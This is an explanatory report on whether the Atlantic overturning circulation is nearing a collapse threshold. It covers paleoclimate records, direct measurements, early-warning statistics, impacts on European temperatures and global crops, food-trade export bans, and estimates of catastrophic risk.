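Climate models disagree about how close the Atlantic circulation (AMOC) is to a threshold, so researchers have also looked for evidence in observations. Ice and mud hold traces of abrupt changes in the distant past. Instruments have measured the AMOC continuously since 2004, and longer records of sea temperature may contain statistical signs that it is losing stability.

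### Abrupt changes in ice and mud

Snow that falls on central Greenland forms a new layer each year and slowly turns to ice, so a core drilled through the ice sheet is a dated record of the local climate. During the last ice age, Greenland warmed abruptly about 25 times, in what researchers call Dansgaard-Oeschger events. In a typical event, the temperature jumped within a few decades, fell slowly for centuries or longer, and then dropped back to its old level. The Younger Dryas, which began about 12,900 years ago, was the last long cold interval before the present warm period. The clearest cold spell within the warm period came about 8,200 years ago.

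| Event | Change in Greenland | Speed | How long the new state lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dansgaard-Oeschger events, about 115,000 to 14,700 years ago | Warming of 5–16°C | A few decades | Centuries to several thousand years |
| End of the Younger Dryas, 11,700 years ago | Warming of about 10°C | Decades, with much of the change in a few years | Until now |
| 8,200-year event | Cooling of 3–6°C | A few decades or less | 150 to 200 years |

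Researchers date the ice by counting its annual layers, which they identify from seasonal changes in dust and chemistry. The count puts the end of the Younger Dryas at 11,700 years ago, give or take about a century. Counting errors add up with depth and reach about 2,600 years for ice 60,000 years old. The speed of an event is more certain than its date, because a miscount over a few dozen layers amounts to only a few years.

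Researchers estimate past temperatures in Greenland mainly from the oxygen in the ice. Snow that forms in colder air contains less of the heavy isotope oxygen-18, but the proportion also depends on the season of the snowfall and the source of the moisture. Nitrogen in trapped air bubbles provides a check. When the surface warms suddenly, the packed snow below is still cold, and the heavier nitrogen molecules drift towards the colder end. The bubbles preserve this imbalance as they close, and its size indicates how large the temperature change was. For the 8,200-year event, this method gives a cooling of about 3°C, roughly half the National Research Council's older figure. The bubbles also show that methane rose at almost the same time as Greenland's temperature in the warming events. Much of that methane came from distant wetlands, so the changes extended well beyond Greenland.

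Most researchers think changes in the AMOC were involved. Part of the evidence comes from two elements in seabed mud, thorium and protactinium, which form in seawater at a fixed ratio as uranium decays. Thorium sticks to sinking particles and soon reaches the bottom, while protactinium stays dissolved longer, so a strong current carries more of it away. In mud from Heinrich Stadial 1, a cold interval that began about 18,000 years ago, the ratio is close to the one at which the elements form, and many oceanographers took this as a sign of a near-complete shutdown. But the remains of some plankton also carry protactinium down, so the ratio doesn't depend on the current alone. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, report that specialists now consider the evidence for a total collapse, in that interval or in the Younger Dryas, weaker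 than they once did. They still think the strength and structure of the circulation almost certainly changed.

These events show that the climate can change a great deal within decades, but they occurred under glacial conditions, which limits what we can infer from them about the future. Ice sheets covered much of North America and Scandinavia and could release far more fresh water than Greenland does now. Winter sea ice reached far south, and when it retreated, the open water warmed the air, which helps explain why Greenland's temperature rose so much. The fastest changes were also warmings, which probably occurred as the AMOC strengthened. Researchers today worry that it could shut down, and the speed of those warmings is a poor guide to how fast that would happen.

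The 8,200-year event is a closer match, because it happened in a warm period and involved a weakening of the AMOC. However, it was probably triggered by a flood with no modern equivalent, when lakes dammed by the last of the North American ice sheet broke through into Hudson Bay and released more than 100,000 cubic kilometres of water. Greenland now adds about 0.01 Sv of fresh water to the ocean, and at that rate it would take more than 300 years to add as much. The AMOC recovered after the lakes had drained, but the greenhouse gases now warming the ocean will stay in the air for centuries.

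### Two decades of measurements at 26°N

The RAPID array is a line of instruments across the Atlantic at 26°N. Its scientists calculate the strength of the AMOC by adding up three flows. A disused telephone cable on the seabed measures the current between Florida and the Bahamas, because salt water moving through the Earth's magnetic field induces a voltage in it. Satellites measure the wind, which drives the flow at the surface. For the remaining flow, moored instruments record temperature and salinity, which the team uses to calculate the density on each side of the Atlantic and hence the flow between them.

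The National Oceanography Centre's *Latest RAPID data charts the weakening trend in the AMOC* (2025) reports a decline of 0.9 Sv per decade over the first 20 years, with a margin of error of 0.7 Sv. The total loss is between 0.4 and 3.2 Sv, out of an average of about 17. The trend is probably real, but its cause is uncertain because the AMOC also strengthens and weakens naturally over decades, and a 20-year decline could be half of such a swing. The RAPID team wants to keep measuring until at least 2034 before deciding whether the decline is natural or human-made.

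Researchers draw different conclusions from this trend. McCarthy, Hug and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise in the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation at 26°N*, find it consistent with climate models' projections but not with a collapse in the middle of this century. Rahmstorf and Caesar (2026), in *The AMOC is weakening*, point out that a decline of 0.8 Sv per decade would bring the AMOC down to about 10 Sv by 2100. In the extended model runs that Drijfhout and colleagues analysed, the AMOC later shut down in every run where it had fallen below about that level. Both arguments extrapolate a short trend over many decades. Given the margin of error alone, the flow in 2100 could be anywhere between about 4 and 16 Sv, and a circulation near a threshold may not weaken at a steady rate.

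Moorings along the western edge of the Atlantic show a steeper decline. Rahmstorf and Caesar cite a fall of 2.6 Sv per decade at 26°N between 2004 and 2023, and weakening at three other latitudes. Four separate sets of moorings agree, so a local fault is unlikely. But these figures cover only the western side's contribution to the AMOC, and changes elsewhere can offset part of the decline.

### Has the AMOC already weakened?

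To look further back, researchers use "fingerprints", patterns in temperature or salinity that tend to change with the AMOC. The best known is the "warming hole", a patch of ocean south of Greenland that has cooled over more than a century while most of the world's ocean warmed. A weaker AMOC would bring less heat there. The usual index is the patch's sea-surface temperature minus the global average, and ships' measurements let researchers calculate it from about 1870.

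Rahmstorf and Caesar collected many such indicators. The table gives some of the changes in the AMOC that researchers have inferred from them.

| Indicator | Period | Inferred change in the AMOC |
|---|---|---|
| Heat stored in the Atlantic from 15°S to 45°N | Since the 1950s | −1.3 Sv |
| Warming 1–2 km down near the equator | Since the 1950s | About −2 Sv |
| Falling density of the Irminger Sea | 1950–2019 | About −2.2 Sv |
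| Salt build-up in the South Atlantic | 1900–2017 | About −2 Sv |
| Estimated conversion of surface water into deep water | Since 1960 | −0.8 Sv per decade at 26°N |
| Ocean reanalyses (models corrected with observations) | Various, from 1958 | From −1.4 to +1.0 Sv per decade |

Some researchers conclude that the AMOC has very likely weakened by about 2 Sv (±1 Sv) since the middle of the twentieth century. Some of the individual results are not statistically significant, but they argue that several weak results pointing the same way are strong evidence together. For example, if three independent records each had a one-in-five chance of showing a decline by luck, the chance of all three doing so would be 1 in 125.

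The argument is sound if the records are independent, but they are only partly independent. Researchers use climate models to determine how most of the fingerprints relate to the AMOC, so an error shared by the models would affect many of the estimates at once. The estimates also agree less well than the summary figure suggests. A loss of 0.8 Sv per decade since 1960 comes to about 5 Sv, well outside the stated range. Rahmstorf and Caesar themselves consider reanalyses not yet suitable for reconstructing the AMOC.

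Rahmstorf and Caesar also dispute the most prominent finding of no decline, by Terhaar and colleagues (2025), who inferred the AMOC's strength from the heat the ocean releases to the air. They object that this method leaves out changes in the heat stored in the water, and that the estimates of heat loss come from weather models rather than measurements.

Emirzade, Ajagun-Brauns and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre*, tested the fingerprints in five climate models, where the true strength of the AMOC is known. The traditional temperature fingerprints tracked it poorly, perhaps partly because they also pick up the subpolar gyre, a separate, wind-driven circulation in the same waters. The team then trained a statistical method on each model's simulation of the pre-industrial climate to find which patterns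 of temperature and salinity across the whole Atlantic best matched the AMOC. When they used these patterns to estimate the AMOC in the same model's simulation of 1850–2014, the estimate's correlation with the true AMOC was between 0.68 and 0.89.

For real sea temperatures, however, the results depended on the model used for training. Three of the new fingerprints showed a significant strengthening of the AMOC, one a slight strengthening and one a slight weakening. Emirzade and colleagues caution that they did not design the method for real observations. Their results are therefore weak evidence that the AMOC has kept its strength, and better evidence that the link between surface temperature and the AMOC varies from model to model.

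The dispute is largely about what causes the warming hole. Three of the five models do not produce one, and Rahmstorf and Caesar cite research in which only models with a weakening AMOC could broadly reproduce the observed cooling. On that view, fingerprints trained on the other models deserve little weight. But a simulation without ocean currents has also produced a warming hole, which suggests the atmosphere may be partly responsible. Rahmstorf and Caesar reply that, in the real ocean, heat exchange with the air dampens slow temperature changes in this region instead of causing them. The range of indicators makes some weakening more likely than not, but its size is uncertain, and a loss of 2 Sv alone would not show that a threshold is near.

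### How early-warning signals work

A system can weaken without becoming unstable, so some researchers look for instability directly. After a shock such as an unusually cold winter, a stable system returns to its normal state. Near a threshold, the feedbacks that restore it weaken, so it recovers more slowly, which researchers call critical slowing down. An early-warning signal is a statistical trace of this slowing.

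Let x be how far the system is from its normal state. A simple model of its next value is

next x = r × (present x) + shock

where r is the correlation between successive values. If the system recovers quickly, r is close to 0 and each value says little about the next. If it recovers slowly, r is close to 1 and each value resembles the last. Shocks then pile up before the effects of earlier ones have faded, so x varies more widely. If V is the variance of x and N the variance of the shocks, then V = r²V + N, which gives

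V = N / (1 − r²)

| Correlation r | Variance, as a multiple of N | Steps for half of a shock to fade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 69 |

At the threshold r reaches 1, and the formula no longer gives a finite variance. Researchers remove the seasonal cycle and the long-term trend from a record, calculate r and the variance within a window of perhaps 50 years, and move the window forward a step at a time. If both keep rising by more than chance would explain, they infer that the system is losing stability. They check both because either can rise without a loss of stability. Larger shocks raise the variance, and shocks that last for several steps raise r.

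Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, set out four conditions that the method needs:

1. The system moves slowly towards a threshold at which its normal state becomes unstable.
2. The shocks are small and have no pattern of their own.
3. The record is long, accurate and frequent enough.
4. The system is close enough to the threshold for the standard equations to apply, and the pressure on it changes slowly and in a consistent direction.

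If the conditions are not met, the method can give false alarms or miss a real threshold. The AMOC may not meet the first condition, because fast warming or a chance event could tip it before its normal state becomes unstable.

The amount of data needed is another problem. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years of warning in a full climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Even that may be optimistic. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) compared 50,000 simulated records in which the AMOC collapsed with 50,000 in which it didn't. The standard signals did not differ enough to separate the two groups 200 years before the collapse.

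Early-warning methods can be tested on past climate shifts. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes how to do this by taking the geological record from before an ancient shift and checking how accurately a method would have predicted it. Some shifts did have precursors. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* finds that wet periods in Africa ended after more than a thousand years of flickering, with extreme spells that each lasted 20 to 80 years. But a test that uses only shifts known to have happened can't show how often the same signals appear without a shift following. And no one has observed a comparable system tip under warming as fast as today's.

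### A forecast for the middle of the century

In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used such signals to estimate a date for the collapse. They took the temperature of the warming-hole region from 1870 to 2020 and subtracted twice the global average, to allow for faster warming at high latitudes. The variance and correlation of the resulting series had both been above their normal range since about 1970.

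They then assumed that the AMOC was approaching a threshold of the same general type as in Stommel's model, and that the pressure on it had grown at a constant rate since 1924, the starting year that best fitted the data. Under these assumptions, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the threshold. Extending the line to zero gave 2057. A second method, which fitted the whole model to the data at once, gave 2065, with a 95 per cent range of 2037 to 2109. News reports at the time often gave the range as 2025 to 2095.

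The range covers the statistical uncertainty only if the assumptions hold. When Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen tested one of them by subtracting the global average once instead of twice, the estimate moved to 2123 and the range to 2075–2288. The forecast also extends further beyond the data than it seems to, because each estimate of the recovery rate comes from a window of about 50 years and describes its midpoint. The latest estimate is therefore for the mid-1990s, some 60 years before the predicted date.

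Ben-Yami and Boers (2024) repeated the exercise with other fingerprints and data sets and obtained dates from 2050 to 8065, even when they accepted the assumptions about the threshold. In 2021, Boers had reported signs that the AMOC was losing stability. There is stronger evidence for that loss of stability than for a predictable date. Emirzade and colleagues found that four of the five new fingerprints also showed slower recovery in real sea temperatures, but none of these trends was significant after the team smoothed the data over 30 years. In the models, the fingerprints tracked the strength of the AMOC more reliably than changes in its recovery.

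A more basic objection is that the signals may not show whether all or only part of the AMOC is about to collapse. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, extended Stommel's model by splitting the northern box into one for the Labrador and Irminger Seas and one for the Nordic Seas. If one box receives both more fresh water and more warmth, sinking stops there first, and the AMOC collapses only partly. If the extra fresh water comes with slightly colder air, the whole circulation can collapse at once. The early-warning signals look much the same in both cases.

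The signals also depended on what Lohmann measured. The strength of the flow hardly became more variable until the threshold was very close. The sum of scaled temperature and salinity in the vulnerable box gave a strong signal much earlier. Measurements from the other box gave no useful warning, even when the entire circulation was about to fail. After a partial collapse, some measurements became less variable as the next threshold approached, which an observer would mistake for recovery.

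Lohmann also tested the assumption behind the predicted date, that the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line. In several simple models it falls quickly at first and more slowly later, so a straight line puts the threshold too early. In a simple model of sea ice it falls slowly at first and more quickly later, so the prediction comes too late. The three-box model is far too simple to show which error applies to the real Atlantic, but it does show that a good statistical fit cannot rule out either error.

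Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, proposed a signal based on the physics of the circulation. They simulated a collapse and found that the fresh water carried by the AMOC across the southern edge of the Atlantic reached a minimum beforehand. They infer from reanalyses that the real AMOC is moving towards a threshold, but the signal does not show when it would get there. The signal has a clearer physical meaning than variance, but it comes from a simulation in which added fresh water caused the collapse, and the reanalyses differ on the AMOC's recent history.

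### What 61 experts concluded

In early June 2026, 61 oceanographers, climate scientists, specialists in past climates and mathematicians met to discuss whether the Atlantic circulation can collapse, whether it has before and whether it will. MacGilchrist and colleagues, who organised the workshop, based their report on recordings, notes and a survey of the participants.

The participants broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the world warms, but not on how fast or with what consequences. They also agreed that 20 years of direct measurements are not enough to separate human influence from natural variation. They judged that early-warning statistics, including those based on critical slowing down, are not yet good enough to use on the real ocean. They had significant concerns about false alarms, and the statistics are not informative enough without a better physical understanding of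 the ocean.

The participants disagreed most about whether the AMOC has weakened since about 1850. They also disagreed about whether the warming hole is a reliable fingerprint and whether realistic warming could tip the AMOC. Many thought it plausible that the circulation has more than one stable state, but they disputed how likely greenhouse gases are to push it from one to another.

The report recommends testing for thresholds in models by raising carbon dioxide instead of adding fresh water, since the two weaken the AMOC in different ways. This affects much of the research on early warning, including the simulations by Boulton and colleagues and the freshwater signal proposed in 2024. The report came from a workshop rather than a formal assessment, and other specialists might have weighed the evidence differently. But its verdict on early-warning signals carries weight because people who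 develop such methods took part.

### Monitoring and deciding without a date

In the largest effort to improve on this, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, is trying to build an early-warning system for the Greenland Ice Sheet and the subpolar gyre. ARIA's *Forecasting Tipping Points* puts the budget at £114 million, up from £81 million, and lists 25 teams working on cheaper sensors, measurements at sea and on the ice, and new models. In August 2026, the agency announced a second phase, intended to turn the research into a usable warning system (ARIA, 2026). In an article for WWF, the programme's staff acknowledged that such a system "may not even be possible".

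The programme is an example of one country paying for a global public good without waiting for a treaty. It can't supply quick answers, because better instruments can measure today's ocean more closely but can't fill in missing measurements from 1950.

Nobody can yet tell from data where the AMOC's threshold lies or how much time is left before it. The most widely used estimate has a range of more than 6°C, and van Westen and colleagues doubt that a single temperature is meaningful. The claim that a collapse could come before states can respond through treaties therefore remains plausible but unproven. A government that waits for a reliable warning may never get one, and the absence of a warning is not evidence of safety. Uncertainty about the threshold also tends to weaken cooperation between states (see the section on game theory).

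How much this matters depends on the decision. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that an action with no cost needs no warning, while a costly one has to be weighed against the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50 if the AMOC collapsed. It is worth taking if the chance of collapse is above 2 per cent, so a warning that raised the estimate from 5 to 10 per cent would not change the decision. If the measure cost 10 units, it would be worth taking only above 20 per cent, and a good warning could change the decision.

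Emission cuts whose local benefits cover their cost are worth making whatever the chance of collapse. Expensive preparation for one particular outcome is harder to justify. For example, a northern European city could spend heavily on rebuilding its heating and water systems for much colder winters, but nobody can yet forecast whether those winters will come.

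## From abrupt change to global catastrophe: impact studies and risk estimates

The amount worth spending to guard against an abrupt climate change depends on both its likelihood and the harm it would do. Some of the harm is direct, as when cold, drought or seawater makes land unfit to farm or live on. The rest comes from how people respond, for example by hoarding grain, leaving home or going to war. Researchers have traced these effects furthest for a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation (AMOC), so it is the example used here.

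### A colder Europe on a warmer planet

The simplest experiment is to shut down the AMOC in a model climate without greenhouse warming, which isolates the effect of the circulation. Van Westen and colleagues did this in the Community Earth System Model when they developed their freshwater signal. Winter sea ice spread south to 50°N, the latitude of Cornwall, and deepened the cold by reflecting sunlight that open water would have absorbed. The study's preprint, *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023), reports that temperatures in several European cities fell by 5–15°C. Across a broad area of north-western Europe, the air cooled by more than 1°C per decade, about four times the current rate of global warming. In a similar OECD experiment with a British model, HadGEM3, average annual temperatures fell by 3–8°C in Europe and by 1–3°C in North America.

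A real AMOC collapse would come on top of global warming, which would offset some of the cooling. Van Westen and Baatsen simulated this combination in *European Temperature Extremes Under Different AMOC Scenarios* (2025). With the AMOC shut down and the world about 2°C above pre-industrial levels, north-western Europe was still colder than it is today. Keating (2025) gives results for individual cities in *Ocean current ‘collapse’ could trigger ‘profound cooling’ in northern Europe*. London's winters would average 1.9°C, with a cold extreme of −19.3°C about once in ten years. Oslo's winters would average −16.5°C, with a one-in-ten-year extreme of −47.9°C. Oslo would also stay below freezing all day on 169 days a year. Summers would be only slightly cooler than under warming alone.

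In a world more than 4°C warmer, the same model produced no net cooling in northern Europe. Alastrué de Asenjo and Schaumann, in *How much AMOC weakening would cool Europe in a warming climate?*, found a similar pattern in 72 new simulations. Under low emissions, a large weakening of the AMOC could leave sizeable parts of Europe colder than before industrialisation, while under high emissions most regions would not cool overall. So even if the AMOC were certain to collapse, it would be unclear whether a European city should prepare for more cold or more heat.

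The figures for London and Oslo also describe a distant future. Because the model is too stable, van Westen and Baatsen again had to add an unrealistic amount of fresh water, and they then let the climate settle. Alejandra Sanchez-Franks, who was not involved, told Keating that the results describe conditions some 200 years after the change, not the first decades, when people would have to adapt.

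Such cold would be very expensive, but it would not by itself make Europe uninhabitable. The OECD matched European cities with places that already have the climate those cities would get if the AMOC collapsed without global warming. Paris would have a climate like Copenhagen's, and Berlin one like Stockholm's. The comparison uses monthly averages, so it misses the extremes, and Paris doesn't have Copenhagen's buildings or heating. Still, an AMOC collapse would have to cause a global catastrophe mainly through its effects on food.

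### Rain and farmland

A belt of heavy rain circles the Earth near the equator and shifts towards whichever hemisphere is warmer. If the AMOC shut down, the Northern Hemisphere would cool and the belt would move south, away from regions that depend on its summer rains. In the OECD's simulation, India lost more than half its rainfall. That is probably a high estimate, since it comes from one model. The average loss across several models is 19 per cent in India and 29 per cent in West Africa, according to *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026). Even these smaller losses would affect hundreds of millions of people, many of them farmers without irrigation.

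The OECD's analysts then calculated where wheat, maize and rice could still grow. For each patch of land and each of 150 simulated years, they checked whether temperature and rainfall stayed within each crop's limits for a full growing season. They counted land as suitable for a crop if these conditions were met in more than 90 per cent of the years.

| Crop | Suitable land lost through AMOC collapse alone | With 2.5°C of global warming as well |
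|---|---|---|
| Wheat | Nearly a quarter | About half of the remainder lost too |
| Maize | 16% | About half of the remainder lost too |
| Rice | Small change | Slightly more suitable land than today |

Taken literally, these figures leave about 38 per cent of the original wheat land and 42 per cent of the maize land. Global Tipping Points' *Communities, economies and displacement* (2023) puts the total loss lower, at nearly half for each crop. Tim Lenton, who contributed to the OECD study, told the University of Exeter that the collapse doubled the harm that 2.5°C of warming does to staple crops.

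Suitable land is only a rough guide to food production. The OECD did not check how much of the lost land farmers use now, and its method does not account for irrigation or hardier varieties. It also added the warming from one simulation to the effects of an AMOC collapse from another, which left out any interaction between the two. Estimated losses of output are much smaller. *Global Tipping Points* (2023) cites a simulation in which an AMOC collapse reduced plant growth worldwide by 5 per cent, with gains in some regions. *Assessing the Risk of Global Catastrophic Food Failure from AMOC Collapse*, a working paper based on preliminary modelling, projects that crop yields would fall by 11 per cent, food prices would rise by 30 to 100 per cent, and another 100 to 500 million people would become undernourished.

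In a worst case reported in Farmers Weekly's *Crop yields could plummet if vital ocean current collapses*, the share of British land suited to arable farming drops from 32 to 7 per cent, but the net value of British farming falls by only 10 per cent, or £346 million a year. A rich country could easily afford to import the missing grain if other countries had grown enough and were willing to sell it.

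### Harvests that fail together

When one region has a bad harvest, stocks and imports usually fill the gap. This works less well if harvests fail in several of the main growing regions, or breadbaskets, in the same year. *Weather Extremes Shock Maize Production* cites an analysis of data from 1961 to 2016 in which the yearly chance of dangerous weather in all the maize breadbaskets at once rose from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent.

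Harvests in distant regions can fail together because the same winds affect them. The jet stream, a fast current of air high above the middle latitudes, sometimes settles into a pattern of five or seven large waves around the Northern Hemisphere. Some regions then stay hot and dry for weeks while others stay cool and wet. *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated* (Kornhuber, Lesk and colleagues, 2023) compared such summers with national harvest records from 1960 to 2014. In years with repeated seven-wave events, combined wheat and maize yields fell by up to 7 per cent in East Asia, 6 per cent in North America and 3 per cent in Eastern Europe.

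Climate models reproduced the wave patterns well but underestimated the heat and drought at the surface. When the team fed the simulated weather into a crop model, the average loss from the seven-wave pattern was close to zero, compared with about 3 per cent in the records. Forecasts that rely on these models therefore probably understate the risk of joint failures. However, Kornhuber and colleagues found no trend in the number of wave events so far, and the models do not project stronger waves on average.

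Warming also raises the risk by drying many regions at once. *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes* (Bevacqua, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports how often soils in the breadbaskets would be as dry as in the driest fifth of pre-industrial years. With 2°C of global warming, results ranged across models from one year in five, the same as before industrialisation, to more than seven years in ten. If droughts in three regions were independent, the chance of all three in the same year would be 0.8 per cent at the low end of that range and 34 per cent at the high end.

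In 10 of the 42 models, drought at 2°C was well above the average result for 4°C. Many of the other models show hardly any change, and Bevacqua and colleagues want researchers to check whether those 10 are physically plausible. A dry year by this definition doesn't necessarily mean a failed harvest, since farmers can irrigate. But the result means limiting warming to 2°C would not rule out severe stress on the world's food supply, even if no tipping point were crossed.

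Adaptation would reduce the losses but not eliminate them. Climate Impact Lab's *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* estimates what farmers actually do in hotter places and finds that each degree of warming reduces production by 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4 per cent of recommended consumption. An AMOC collapse or a run of droughts would hit a food system that warming had already left with less surplus.

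### Export bans

*The Global Food Trade Network as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) uses wheat to illustrate how a shortage spreads through trade step by step. A heatwave reduces the harvest in Russia, and the government restricts exports to keep bread cheap at home. Egypt and Turkey, which normally buy Russian wheat, have to buy elsewhere, which drives up the world price. Other exporters may then impose their own bans. The review concludes from models of past crises that trade policy affects the severity of the shock more than the size of the lost harvest does.

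A small fall in the world harvest can cause a much larger fall in imports. Suppose the world grows 100 units of wheat and exports 25, and the harvest in the exporting countries falls by 5. If every country shared the loss proportionally, each would have 5 per cent less wheat. If the exporters kept their own consumption unchanged, importers would lose a fifth of their imports. If exporters with half the trade stopped selling, imports would fall by at least half, though the world would still have 95 per cent of its wheat.

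Governments restricted exports in both recent food crises. According to *Bilateral Trade Welfare Impacts of India’s Export Ban of Non-Basmati Rice*, 36 countries did so during the 2008–2012 crisis, raising the prices of wheat, rice and other major commodities by more than 30 per cent. By June 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 34 countries had restrictions on exports of food and fertiliser. Traders and households can worsen a crisis by stockpiling. *Propagating shocks and transitions across networked food systems* describes how a ban can set off a spiral of speculation and hoarding after even a modest shortfall.

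The effects depend on the crop. *Comprehensive Resilience Assessment of Global Staple Food Trade Networks* simulated how crop failures would spread through the 2024 grain trade. A wheat failure starting in Russia first hit Turkey, Egypt, the rest of North Africa and Brazil, and later reached India and Pakistan. A maize failure in the United States disrupted the most regions at once. A rice failure in India affected a smaller area, but more than two billion people in South and South-East Asia depend on rice.

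An export ban is a decentralised response that may protect consumers at home but leaves less food for other countries. The argument for acting without waiting for agreement is therefore much weaker for food trade than for emission cuts, which benefit other countries too. Local food reserves could reduce the pressure for bans (see the section on cities, regions and communities).

### How past societies fared

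History offers some evidence on how societies respond to sudden climate shocks. A volcanic eruption in 536 dimmed the sun across much of the Northern Hemisphere, and another followed around 540. European summers cooled by roughly 2°C, and people abandoned many farms and villages in Scandinavia. The eastern Roman Empire also suffered a devastating plague from 541, yet it survived for another nine centuries.

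The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia killed tens of thousands of people nearby and caused the "year without a summer" in Europe and North America in 1816. Harvests failed, grain prices roughly doubled in many European markets, and hunger and typhus spread. Food riots broke out, but no European state collapsed. The cold lasted only a few years, and many governments bought grain or organised relief.

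The seventeenth century fell within the Little Ice Age, a long cool period. In *Global Crisis* (2013), the historian Geoffrey Parker links the century's cold and drought to a wave of wars and revolts around the world. In China, the Ming dynasty fell in 1644 after years of drought, famine and rebellion. But as in the Maya city of Caracol, the climate alone did not determine the outcome. The Dutch Republic had its golden age in the same cold decades, and Japan recovered from a severe famine around 1640 and enjoyed a long peace.

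Cases like these are easy to misread because historians tend to notice the disasters. Suppose 100 societies went through a severe cold spell and ten collapsed. Someone who studied only those ten would find cold before every collapse and might conclude that cold is usually fatal, although 90 societies survived it. To measure the effect of the cold, they would also need to know how often societies collapsed in ordinary decades. And if the date of a drought is uncertain by 50 years, a researcher can match it to almost any crisis of the period.

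Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022), in *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, conclude from the historical research that climate has rarely destroyed a society by itself, and that collapses more often followed a combination of pressures. They do not find this reassuring, because it suggests that societies have failed under climate shocks they could have survived. They also want researchers to study successes, such as cities on sinking ground that built sea defences instead of moving.

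The past may be a poor guide in other ways. The cold after an eruption fades within years, while the effects of an AMOC collapse could last for centuries. Modern societies have more wealth, better transport and better medicine than those of 1816, but many more of them depend on food from other continents. There has also never been a global collapse, so historical cases cannot show how often a climate shock leads to one.

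### Putting numbers on catastrophe

Researchers use different thresholds for a catastrophe. Steel and colleagues define the collapse of a civilisation as the loss of its ability to keep order and provide basic necessities such as food and water, and they describe three degrees of collapse. In a local collapse, vulnerable places fail while the rest of the world mostly adapts. They give the Syrian civil war as a possible example, though other researchers dispute how much drought contributed to the war. In the "broken world", many cities and states fail and the survivors face lasting shortages. In a global collapse, no functioning states or large cities remain. Steel and colleagues expect this worst case to develop over a century or more, as each round of failures weakens the remaining places.

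In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues define global catastrophic risk as the chance of losing a quarter of the world's population, about two billion people, together with severe disruption of vital systems such as food. They call a loss of 10 per cent, or about 800 million people, "decimation". The projected effect of an AMOC collapse on food would not be a global catastrophe by these standards, since even 500 million more undernourished people would not mean 500 million deaths. It would be a global catastrophe under the broader definition of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale.

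Neither Steel and colleagues nor Kemp and colleagues estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They argue that scientists have studied the worst outcomes too little to support an estimate. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change within the next century at about 1 in 1,000, a personal judgement based on a review of the evidence.

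John Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), a book-length report, puts the risk lower. Halstead expects about 2.7°C of warming under current policies, with a 5 per cent chance of 4°C and well under a 1 per cent chance of 6°C. None of the report's models put the risk of extinction from direct effects above 1 in 100,000. Halstead's best guess for indirect effects, chiefly war between major powers, is also around 1 in 100,000, and he finds it hard to justify a figure above 1 in 1,000.

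Segall and Margetts reach a much higher figure in a 2026 essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. They assume a 2 per cent chance that 3°C of warming is enough to make civilisation collapse, and a 50 per cent chance that the world reaches 3°C:

0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

The result is 1 per cent, ten times Ord's figure. Segall and Margetts write that it "approximately doubles" the total existential risk, but that is true only if the risk was already about 1 per cent. Adding it to Ord's estimate would multiply the risk by eleven.

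The 2 per cent is an assumption not based on any model or data. If it were 0.2 per cent, the result would match Ord's. The calculation also treats every collapse as an existential catastrophe, although people might rebuild. If one collapse in ten were permanent, the existential risk would again be 1 in 1,000. Segall and Margetts manage Climate Hub, an advocacy group that wants governments to develop ways of intervening directly in the climate. They acknowledge that this bias matches their argument.

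The UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries planned, as insurers do, for bad outcomes as well as the most likely one. *Planetary Solvency* (2025), its report with University of Exeter scientists, ranks possible outcomes by severity. The worst category combines warming of 3°C or more by 2050 with over four billion deaths and a loss of at least half of global economic output. These combinations help in deciding what to guard against, but they are not forecasts. Warming of 3°C by 2050 would be far faster than Halstead expects, and none of the food studies above suggests losses on that scale.

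| Source | Outcome | Estimate | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within a century | 1 in 1,000 | Rests on judgement |
| Halstead | Extinction from direct effects | Below 1 in 100,000 | Possible tipping points still unknown |
| Halstead | Existential catastrophe from indirect effects | About 1 in 100,000 | Very little research on climate and major wars |
| Segall and Margetts | Collapse caused by 3°C of warming | 1 in 100 | No evidence for the 2%; ignores recovery |
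| Institute and Faculty of Actuaries | Over four billion deaths | A severity category, not a forecast | No model linking warming to deaths |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap comes from indirect effects. There is little support for the idea that heat or crop losses alone could kill everyone, and Segall and Margetts do not claim that they could. They argue that repeated disasters would use up the money and attention that governments need for other dangers, such as pandemics. Steel and colleagues describe two similar mechanisms. Food shortages could provoke conflict and export bans that make it harder to adapt, or a weakened society could collapse when a war or a pandemic struck.

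*Longtermists should take climate change very seriously* describes a more specific path, in which water shortages and migration lead to war between nuclear-armed states such as India and Pakistan. It cites a projection that climate change could force 216 million people to move within their countries by 2050. A commenter replied that 7.4 million people moved between US states in 2019, a rate that would produce a similar total over the same period. But people who move for a job are in a very different position from those who flee a flood.

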